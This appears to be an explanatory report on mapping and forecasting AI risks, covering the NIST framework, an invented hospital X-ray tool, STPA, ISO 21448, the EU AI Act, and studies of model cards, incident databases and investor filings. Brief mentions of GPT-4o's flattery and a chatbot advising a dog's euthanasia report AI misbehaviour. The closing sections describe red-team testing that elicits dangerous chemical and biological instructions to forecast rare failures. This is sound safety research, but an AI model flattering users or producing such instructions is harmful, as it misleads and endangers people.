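Risk assessors often multiply a harm's likelihood by its magnitude, but very different harms can have the same product. Suppose 300 patients a year wait one extra day for a report because a tool moves flagged images ahead of theirs, while three patients wait an extra 100 days because the tool misses their tumours. Each problem adds 300 days of waiting. An extra day will rarely affect a patient's treatment, whereas 100 days could let a cancer spread. The hospital needs to see likelihood and magnitude separately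 to notice this difference.

The organization then compares the risks with the most risk it will accept, a tolerance it should have set under Map 1.5. It uses this comparison to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST wants this decision to be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interest in it, which is hard to achieve when the company that maps the risks also sells the product.

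The Playbook adds that an organisation may consider a no-go if a system's risks are prohibitively difficult to map. Without this advice, a system that nobody understands could pass more easily than a well-studied one, because fewer of its problems would be known.

But the advice is weak, because NIST does not define "prohibitively difficult" and an organisation only has to consider stopping. Applied strictly, it could rule out many public chatbots, although NIST does not draw that conclusion. Deciding not to deploy a system can also do harm. If a hospital rejects the X-ray tool, its images stay in the old queue, where some that show tumours already wait too long. The fair comparison is with current practice, and NIST suggests measuring a system's performance against a human baseline.

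### Handing the risks over to testers

If the organisation decides to proceed, testers use the map to decide what to look for. Under Measure 2.5, the organisation shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far its results apply beyond the conditions in which developers built it. For the X-ray tool, that means testing it on images from the hospital's own scanners and patients.

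Measure 2.6, on safety, requires that the remaining risk not exceed the organisation's tolerance and that the system be able to fail safely, particularly when someone uses it beyond its knowledge limits. Testers could give the X-ray tool a child's image, a sideways image and a picture of a knee. A safe tool would display an error and leave each image in its normal place in the queue, instead of labelling the knee "not suspicious".

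NIST directs these safety tests at the risks identified in Map, so a risk missing from the map may never be tested. Known risks can also go untested. OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery before the GPT-4o update, but none of the release tests measured it. In Measure 1.1, NIST addresses that gap by asking organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any they will not or cannot measure. A written note that nobody was measuring flattery might have given the uneasy expert testers more influence.

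### The framework's present state

NIST had not released a revised framework by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains current. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST. Map 1.2 will probably change, because it calls for a team that reflects demographic diversity. The framework's items on knowledge limits, test data, scope and likelihood mention none of those subjects. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

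NIST has continued to write profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines another for operators of critical infrastructure.

### Operational design domains

NIST's questions apply to any AI system, but safety engineers have developed more specific methods, several of them for vehicles. One is to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. A driverless taxi's domain might include certain streets, speeds of up to 65 miles an hour and light rain, but exclude snow.

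An organisation can complete NIST's Map 2.2 simply by documenting a system's knowledge limits. A self-driving car's operating domain resembles a list of such limits, but the car has to act on it. Under the automated driving standard published by SAE International, an engineering association, the system should engage only inside its domain. If a fully driverless car is about to leave the domain, it must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Engineers therefore have to describe each limit in terms of something the car can detect, and decide in advance what the car will do there.

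The X-ray tool could work in the same way. An image file usually records the patient's age, the viewing angle and the scanner model. The software could check these details before running the AI model and reject any image outside the agreed conditions. These checks would still miss a change in the hospital's criteria for suspicious nodules.

A domain also describes the surroundings of one vehicle at a time. Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights, so a description of one intersection would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco, where too many cars needed replies from remote staff at the same time. To include that problem, engineers would have had to treat the availability of remote staff as an operating condition.

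### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better suited to problems of this kind. Older methods of hazard analysis often start with a component and ask how it could break. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed. It has four steps:

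1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a late cancer diagnosis, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive.
3. Take each control action and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Find scenarios that could cause each unsafe action.

The X-ray tool's main control action is to move an image to the front of the queue. STPA lists four ways an action can be unsafe, and analysts check the action against each in turn.

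| How the action can be unsafe | For the X-ray tool | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | An image with a tumour stays where it is | The model misses the tumour |
| It happens when it should not | Healthy patients' images overtake urgent ones | A new scanner's grain looks like disease |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The flag appears after the radiologist has read the image | The hospital's server is overloaded |
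| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The image loses its priority before anyone reads it | Flags expire at midnight |

The first row leads to a harm that the model's accuracy figures would not show. Suppose 100 images are waiting and the tool flags 20 of them. The flagged images move to places 1 to 20, so the average place of the other 80 rises from 50.5 to 60.5. A patient whose tumour the tool misses therefore waits, on average, for ten more images than without the tool. The wait is longer still if newly flagged images keep joining the front of the queue. A maximum waiting time for unflagged images would limit the delay.

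A team using NIST's questions could also identify this harm, but only if somebody thought of it. STPA gives analysts a procedure for generating possibilities, and its diagram includes people as well as machines. For Waymo's remote checks, the control action is a worker's confirmation that a car may proceed. When analysts ask what happens if the confirmation comes too late, they identify the hazard of a car stopped in the road, and then look for what could delay the reply.

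The method still depends on the diagram, because analysts will not examine the actions of anyone they leave out of it. A long analysis can produce hundreds of scenarios, and because the method doesn't estimate how likely each one is, the team then needs something like Map 5.1 to decide which to deal with first.

### Searching for unknown dangers

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that can arise even when nothing is broken. For example, software may mistake a white lorry for bright sky even though the camera works perfectly. Freedom from unreasonable risk of this kind is called "safety of the intended functionality" in the standard, which also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor.

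ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles a familiar situation well | Engineers know that low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has thought of the situation, but the car would cope | Nobody has thought of the situation, and the car would fail |

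Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous areas. To find new dangers, they analyse past accidents, combine conditions in simulation and drive on real roads. Each danger they discover moves from the unknown area to the known one. They can then redesign the car, or restrict its domain so that it avoids the situation.

Nobody can count the unknown dangers directly, but testing can limit how often they occur. If dangerous failures happen at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is about $e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

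$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The hospital would need to test the X-ray tool on about 30,000 images without a single dangerous failure to be 95 percent confident that such failures occur on fewer than one image in 10,000. This assumes that the images come from the population the hospital will use the tool on, and that someone would recognise any dangerous failure.

NIST also tells organisations to consider unknown factors, but its questions do not include a numerical target for them. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable remaining risk and gathers evidence that the vehicle meets them. Unlike a list of questions, these criteria let the team decide when it has searched enough. However, demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases.

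### What the law and the standards ask for

NIST's framework is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will make part of this work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and repeat the process throughout the system's life.

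The provider must first try to remove each risk through design, then control what it cannot remove, and give users the information and training they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also set measures and thresholds in advance and test the system against them before it goes on sale.

More risks probably become reasonably foreseeable as researchers publish failures. The developers of the skin-lesion model may have had little reason to think about surgical ink, but a company that built a similar model today would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. For dangers that nobody foresaw, Article 9 relies on monitoring after release and requires the provider to evaluate any further risks found in the monitoring data.

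The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. It would therefore probably not cover a shortage of CT appointments, even if the shortage cancelled the tool's entire benefit. NIST's questions about context would cover the shortage, and a hospital can ask those questions regardless of what the supplier has done.

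Article 9 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the technical standards, guidance and arrangements for checking compliance were not ready.

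The later date would apply to the X-ray tool if its supplier sold it in the EU. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that medical software is high-risk if an outside body must assess whether it meets the rules. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment. Suppliers of medical devices already have to manage risks under other EU laws, and Article 9 lets them combine that process with the one it requires. The Commission has yet to publish its guidelines on how to do so, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

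ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Organisations that follow it document the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, its data and model, where it will be deployed, who it could affect, and its likely benefits and harms. Most of this overlaps with Map.

The standard gives more guidance on how to run the assessment. An organisation decides who is responsible, who approves the result, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review, and which changes should lead to a new assessment. These arrangements could matter as much as the assessment questions. For example, Waymo's remote checks suited a small fleet, and a rule requiring reassessment each time the fleet doubled would have given the company several chances to reconsider them. However, the standard is voluntary, and an organisation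 that follows every step can still miss the harm that later occurs.

### A risk map for the X-ray tool

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy the tool. It could combine NIST's questions with the other methods in a short map.

| Question asked | Limit revealed | Test it calls for | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scanners and patients supplied the training images? (Map 2.3) | The tool may misread portable X-rays | Score local images separately for each scanner | Which scanners the tool may serve |
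| What does "suspicious" mean in the training labels? (Map 2.3) | If the labels came from old reports, the model may have learned radiologists' mistakes | Compare its flags with later diagnoses | Whether to trust the supplier's accuracy figures |
| How common is the disease among our patients? (Map 1.1) | Most alarms may be false | Calculate the share of correct alarms from local prevalence, then check it in a silent trial | Where to set the threshold |
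| What happens to an image outside the tool's limits? (Map 2.2) | The tool may label it "not suspicious" | Submit unsuitable images on purpose | Whether the software must block them |
| How will radiologists treat unflagged images? (Map 3.5) | They may read them late or less carefully | Have radiologists read a set that includes known model errors | Training, and a maximum waiting time |
| What can the supplier change? (Map 4.1) | An update may alter the tool's behaviour without changing its average score | Repeat local tests and stress tests after each update | Contract terms on notice and on returning to the old version |
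| What happens after the report? (Map 5.1) | Faster reports may not bring faster diagnoses | Time every step from X-ray to diagnosis | Whether to buy the tool or pay for more CT scans |

In the silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on current X-rays without showing anyone the output. This is safe, but it produces little evidence about missed cancers. Of 1,000 X-rays from primary care, about 14 will involve lung cancer. If the tool flags 12 of those 14, its measured sensitivity is 86 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 57 to 98 percent. With 10,000 X-rays and 120 of 140 cancers flagged, the interval narrows to between 79 and 91 percent. Even then, a hospital that required at least 80 percent sensitivity could not be quite sure that the tool met that minimum.

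The hospital may also have to wait months to learn which patients had cancer. It could test the tool on archived X-rays with known diagnoses, but older images may come from scanners it no longer owns. It would be sensible to estimate sensitivity from the archive, then use the silent trial to check whether the tool behaves similarly on current images.

Some rows can settle early whether to deploy the tool. Timing the steps after the report requires no AI and little money. If patients wait seven weeks for a CT scan whatever the radiologist does, the hospital may not need to run the other tests. The row on unsuitable images could also lead to a decision not to deploy, unless the supplier agrees to add a check. Most of the other rows lead to conditions on how the hospital uses the tool.

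### A failure the map would probably miss

Some lung tumours do not show on an X-ray, so a normal report cannot rule out cancer. A family doctor whose patient keeps coughing may request a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. If local doctors hear that the hospital uses AI to check every chest X-ray, they may trust normal reports more and request fewer CT scans. Some patients with tumours that do not show on an X-ray would then be diagnosed later.

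In this invented case, neither the tool nor the radiologist has misread an image. The map would probably not show the problem, because family doctors do not use the tool or see its output, and every row covers the images, the supplier or events inside the hospital. The silent trial could not reveal it either, since doctors cannot react to a tool they have not heard of. An STPA diagram might reveal it if the analysts thought to include the family doctor's decision to request a scan.

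To detect the delays after deployment, the hospital would have to follow patients with normal reports and record how long any later cancer diagnosis took, because the delays would not appear among the tool's false alarms or missed flags. Under Map 5.2, NIST recommends collecting feedback from people outside the project once a system is in use. If the hospital asked family doctors, they might mention that they were requesting fewer scans.

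## Does risk mapping anticipate what goes wrong?

Organisations anticipate technical failures fairly often but misuse and harm to wider society much less often, according to research comparing written warnings about AI with later records of harm. This evidence is indirect because companies rarely have to publish their risk maps. Researchers rely on public documents, such as the descriptions developers post with their models and the risks companies report to investors.

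### Model cards and incident databases

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it did in tests and where it may fail. Margaret Mitchell and collaborators proposed the format in 2019, and both large companies and individual developers now use it. A card for the X-ray tool might record that developers tested the tool only on adults. It would probably not mention the hospital's queue or its shortage of CT appointments, because a model card describes the model rather than the system around it.

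An incident database collects accounts of harm after deployment. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors then review the reports and group those about the same event. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses as well as confirmed harms. By March 2025 it held 962 incidents, drawn from 4,743 reports.

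The AI incident database's founders took the idea from aviation, where airlines learn from a shared public record of accidents. Specialist teams investigate air accidents, but the AI database depends mainly on journalists. Critics say that news reports seldom contain the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake. In 2023 the editors began to tag public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had one. A typical entry therefore shows that a system did harm, but not whether its developers expected it.

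### What developers write down

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected every model card available as of July 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects.

| Model cards | Number |
|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 |
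| Cards whose risk section was still the default template | 52,983 |
| Cards whose risk section contained real information | 9,668 |
| Cards left after removing duplicates | 2,672 |

Only about 2 percent of the cards had an informative risk section, and 96 percent of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. Copying is sometimes reasonable, because many of these models are fine-tuned versions of another model, whose warnings may still apply. But fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour, as the experiments with insecure code showed, and a copied section cannot cover those changes. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen slightly, from 17 percent in October 2022 to 14 percent.

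The warnings varied in usefulness. The only warning in some cards was that the model "makes mistakes". Others listed specific problems, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens or with blemishes from photo compression. A hospital or company could test for these problems before relying on the model.

### Warnings compared with recorded harms

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' warnings with an MIT repository of 967 risks that researchers had described in published frameworks, and with the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025. The table shows the percentage of each collection in each category. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed with human labels in 84 percent of a small sample of the developers' risks.

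| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failure | 81 | about 40 | 51 |
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Harm to the economy, society or environment | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

Developers wrote mainly about faults they could see in their own tests, and these faults accounted for about half of the incidents. They rarely mentioned people using a model to do harm. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 percent of the incidents, more than three times the share of developers' warnings that concerned malicious use of any kind.

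Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook fraud and manipulation. The figures support this much better for developers than for researchers. Researchers gave malicious use 17 percent of their attention, not far below its share of incidents, although they gave misinformation less than half the attention its share of incidents would warrant.

Even a relevant warning could be too vague to help. The card for one text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. Criminals have used fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, and a model that produces realistic faces would suit that purpose. But a reader of the card would have to work out who might be cheated and how.

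The comparison has weaknesses too. It counts every copy of a duplicated warning, even when the same paragraph appears on a thousand cards. It also compares whole collections, so the percentages would look much the same whether a developer had warned about the exact harm their model later caused or missed it completely.

### Did companies warn their investors?

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to checking individual warnings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used a language model to assign each incident, and each filing passage about an AI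 risk, to one of 24 types of risk.

For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether those filings named the type of risk concerned.

| Named before the incident? | Named afterwards? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

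Companies had named the type of risk in advance for about 45 percent of incidents. Coverage depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings before or after the event covered 67 percent of system failures (errors, breakdowns and security weaknesses), 58 percent of fraud incidents, and only 2 percent of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In one case of societal harm, changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and nothing in the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, matched it.

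This test is generous because it doesn't penalize warnings that never come true, so a company that named all 24 types of risk would get credit for anticipating every incident. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the types of risk at random among each company's incidents in the same year. After shuffling, 54 percent of system failures still counted as named in advance, compared with 62 percent in the real data. Much of the score for system failures therefore reflects which companies had them and when. For harms to society, the figure was 29 percent after shuffling but 1 percent in the real data, so chance cannot explain why companies left these out.

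In another way the test is too harsh, because a company may know about a danger but leave it out of an investor filing if it considers the danger too small to matter to shareholders. Amazon and Apple had rarely named the relevant risk before an incident, perhaps because a single AI failure makes little difference to a company of that size. The 50 percent of incidents that never appeared in filings are therefore not all failures of foresight, but they do show that investor filings are a poor place to look for harms to people other than investors.

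### Harm to people who never used the system

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Two of the researchers read every case and recorded who suffered harm, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. An incident could have several causes.

Problems in how people used the system contributed to 301 of the incidents, and 198 involved malicious use, often with faked images, voices or videos of real people. Problems from development and testing contributed to 118, including 56 in which the system stated falsehoods as fact. Most incidents harmed people or organizations that had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image or a magazine flooded with machine-written stories.

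An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found the reverse, with most harm falling on users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. If they are right, a team that considers only customers when mapping the risks of a chatbot or an image generator will miss most of the people at risk.

The researchers attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. This is weak evidence that most of the misuse was foreseeable, because news reports seldom reveal what a developer had expected and the true number could be much higher. They also assumed the worst when a report left the outcome unclear. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers treated the advice as wrong.

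### Tools that help teams imagine harms

Several research groups have built software to help teams think of more things that could go wrong. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name that starts from a short description of a planned system. The tool makes a grid with the people affected along one side and the ways the system could misbehave along the other. Each square becomes an unfinished story, such as one about a job applicant the system wrongly rejects, and someone else completes it.

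Buçinca and colleagues had 98 online workers and the language model GPT-3 complete the stories for five invented systems, including one that diagnoses disease. They produced 4,113 examples, of which only 7 percent were nonsense or described no harm. For the diagnosis system, the workers and GPT-3 together suggested an average of 11 kinds of harm for each group affected, compared with about 8 for either alone. Some of that gain must come from having twice as many answers.

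The researchers then showed the results to nine responsible AI professionals. All nine found plausible harms that they doubted they would have thought of themselves. Some worried about how much work it would take to sort through so many suggestions.

Farsight is a tool that works inside the program where someone writes instructions for a language model. It shows news about related incidents and suggests possible uses, the people affected and the harms to them. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on 42 people recruited at Google. Each participant first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a second product with one of three randomly assigned aids: Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined existing methods. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

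People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the last exercise than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3 more. The written guide made almost no difference. Farsight's users also thought more about people who would never use the product. Li and colleagues found that this group suffered most of the harm.

Whether the extra harms were worth listing is harder to judge. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the study, scored how likely and how severe each harm was, and the averages did not change. But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Three of them scored the likelihood of one harm, damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary, as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. If experts differ this much, a team's own ratings may depend largely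 on who gives them.

Some Farsight users complained that the incidents it showed had little to do with their product. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) address this problem with a tool that ranks past incidents by how closely their circumstances match a new product. They asked 21 people familiar with AI to draft a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revise it after using the tool. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the task.

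Tang and colleagues trained RiskLens's ranking program on data up to October 2024, then tested it on products from the next 20 months. In 128 of 150 cases, GPT-4o judged the incident the program recommended more relevant than one chosen by simple text matching. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used in training. The test shows that the program could handle newer products, but not that those products went on to cause similar harm.

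None of the three trials compared the harms people imagined with the harms that later occurred. The trials show that a tool can help a team list more harms, but not that the added harms are the ones that matter.

### Imagination, interests and paperwork

Critics of risk mapping object that a team can only write down the risks it imagines. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, argue that research on harmful AI relies on a small range of examples, chosen to motivate technical fixes. Teams that learn from it may look for the same few problems. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* adds that assessments led by experts can overlook effects on social behaviour, on policy and in other cultures. One participant in the Farsight trial admitted that they had thought only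 about the United States and had never considered that a government might use the product for surveillance.

A second objection is that the mapping is usually done by the organisation that hopes to release the system. Another of Farsight's users said that their first list had been about "protecting the AI company". The investor filings have the same slant because their legal purpose is to describe risks to the company. An outsider would probably have written a different list in both cases.

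The third objection is that mapping turns into paperwork. The clearest evidence is the 52,983 untouched templates on Hugging Face. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a more worrying precedent from cybersecurity. Companies that warned investors about cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were informative. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened. A requirement to map AI risks could have the same effect if nobody checks the quality of the maps.

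Better tools might make this worse. One professional who reviewed AHA! wanted teams to think for themselves first, because a ready-made framework lets them "check boxes" and stop thinking. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Kozlowska (2021) summarises a related argument by Jacob Metcalf and collaborators that the impacts listed in an assessment must stay as close as possible to the harms people actually suffer. Otherwise, an organisation can complete the form without reducing the harm.

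### What defenders can reply

Defenders of risk mapping can argue that a map shouldn't be judged by its first version, because NIST tells organisations to return to the Map function as a system or its setting changes. Organisations may then add a harm they missed at launch. The filings give this argument some support, since the share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in them fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

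Companies did not seem to learn much from their own incidents, though. When a company had not named a risk before an incident, it added the risk afterwards only 9 percent of the time. When it had already named the risk, it nearly always left the passage alone or changed it in ways unrelated to the incident. The improvement came across many types of risk at once, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that general attention to AI drove it.

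Another reply is that a map is meant to guide testing, not to predict events. On this view, the warning about texts longer than 128 tokens succeeds if it leads someone to test long texts, even if no incident follows. This is a fair description of what NIST asks for, but it means a map should be judged by a different standard, which is whether it leads to tests that find faults before release. An organisation could count those faults. None of the studies of model cards, filings or imagination tools measured this.

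The strongest reply is that successful prevention leaves no public record. Suppose 100 products each have one serious hazard, and the teams map 60 of these hazards and fix 50 of those. Of the 50 hazards that remain, 10 were mapped. If all 50 cause incidents, a researcher who starts from the incidents will find that only 20 percent of the hazards behind them were mapped, although the teams mapped 60 percent of all the hazards. Any study that begins with recorded harm will underestimate how many hazards mapping identifies if teams fix much of what they find.

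However, a team that had prevented nothing could make the same argument. A product may have no incidents because the team mapped its risks well, or because it never posed a serious hazard. To tell which, someone would need the organisation's internal record of what it found and changed.

### How reporting bias affects both sides

Incident databases do not sample harms evenly. Li and colleagues expect them to contain too many sensational, easily understood events, such as faked videos of famous people. Faults that companies find during development rarely appear, because companies do not have to publish them. People may also conceal their use of AI at work or in their studies. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases over-represent large companies that the English-language press covers.

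Such differences can distort any comparison of shares. If journalists report one in ten scams but only one in a hundred misread X-rays, 100 scams and 1,000 misreadings each produce ten entries and look equally common. This could explain part of the gap on fraud. Developers may have been right to write mostly about technical faults, if most technical faults never make the news.

The databases also record single events, so harm that builds up slowly tends to be missing. The delays that follow when family doctors request fewer CT scans would probably never be recorded as an incident, because no particular day or patient would be newsworthy. Harm to the economy, society or environment made up 18 percent of the risks researchers listed but only 4 percent of incidents. The incident data cannot show whether researchers worried too much or the harm is too gradual for newspapers to report.

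Critics therefore cannot treat every gap between warnings and incidents as a failure of risk mapping. Defenders have the same problem, because a category with few recorded incidents may have others that nobody reported.

### Comparing organisations that map with those that do not

None of the studies described here compares the harm done by organisations that map their risks with the harm done by similar organisations that do not, which would be the most useful evidence. The Farsight trial had a comparison group, but it compared individuals over about an hour and counted the harms they listed. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a class exercise in which teams filled in one of three prominent assessment forms for an invented chatbot. It found the forms promising for prompting people to imagine harms, but noted that such forms had been tested very little.

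The closest evidence is about publicizing measured results. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit of AI systems whose makers narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups after the auditors published those gaps. In both cases, outsiders could see the results and put pressure on the company. A private map of possible harms doesn't create that pressure, so its effect could be smaller.

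A comparison of companies that map their risks with those that do not would be hard to interpret, because companies that choose to do so are probably more careful in other ways. They may also notice and record more of their own failures, which would make them look worse. A large company could avoid the first problem by randomly choosing which of its product teams carry out a full mapping exercise before release. It could avoid the second by having people who do not know which teams did the exercise look for failures in all the products over the following year. If the teams also sealed their lists of expected harms at launch, the trial would show how many of the later failures they had foreseen and how many of the expected harms did not occur.

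## How well can failures be forecast before release?

A risk map can list the ways a chatbot might fail, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know how often each failure will happen. Forecasts of common, known failures are now fairly good. In OpenAI's tests on its own models, half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate the company later measured. But a few were badly wrong, and rare failures remain much harder to forecast.

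### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer puts 10,000 questions to a chatbot and none of the answers is dangerous. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the highest rate compatible with *n* independent trials and no failures:

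$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05. With 10,000 trials, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, which matches the rule of thumb that *n* is roughly 3/*p*. If people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, that rate would produce 30,000 dangerous answers daily. To lower the bound to one a day, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

The true rate may be far below this upper bound. Carter and Woolson had small medical trials in mind, where even a loose bound can be useful. Up to 31 percent of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. But an upper bound can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. According to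 *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators use the same rule to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, which can make these effects look more common than they are.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same population as the real uses. Ten thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions would justify much less confidence than the formula gives.

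### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was acceptable. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent will nearly always pass a single test, yet it is a thousand times more likely to produce the behaviour than one with a probability of 0.0001 percent. Measuring these probabilities gives developers information about failures even when every recorded answer was safe.

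Jones and colleagues use them to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They first convert each probability *p* to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with *p*. Let ψ(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. For many kinds of behaviour, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *n*:

$$\psi(n) \approx c + d \ln n$$

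The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of *n*. The invented example below uses only two measured points to keep the arithmetic simple.

| How rare the query is | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
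| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has one chance in 10,000 of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 percent.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For four Claude models, they used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst request in larger samples. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. This difference matters because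 a developer who relies on a forecast that is too low could release an unsafe model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can be enough to distinguish a daily failure from one that may never occur. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that test, 75 percent of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

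The method has two main limits. The largest samples were at most 1,000 times the size of those used for forecasting, while a real deployment may be a million times larger than its tests. Jones and colleagues also drew both samples from the same source. After release, people who want to misuse a model will change their requests once they learn what works, so the worst requests may differ in kind from those sampled.

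### Training models whose failures are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the straight-line forecast can fail even without such a change. They used real user messages labeled "toxic" in the WildChat collection and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all 11 models they tested.

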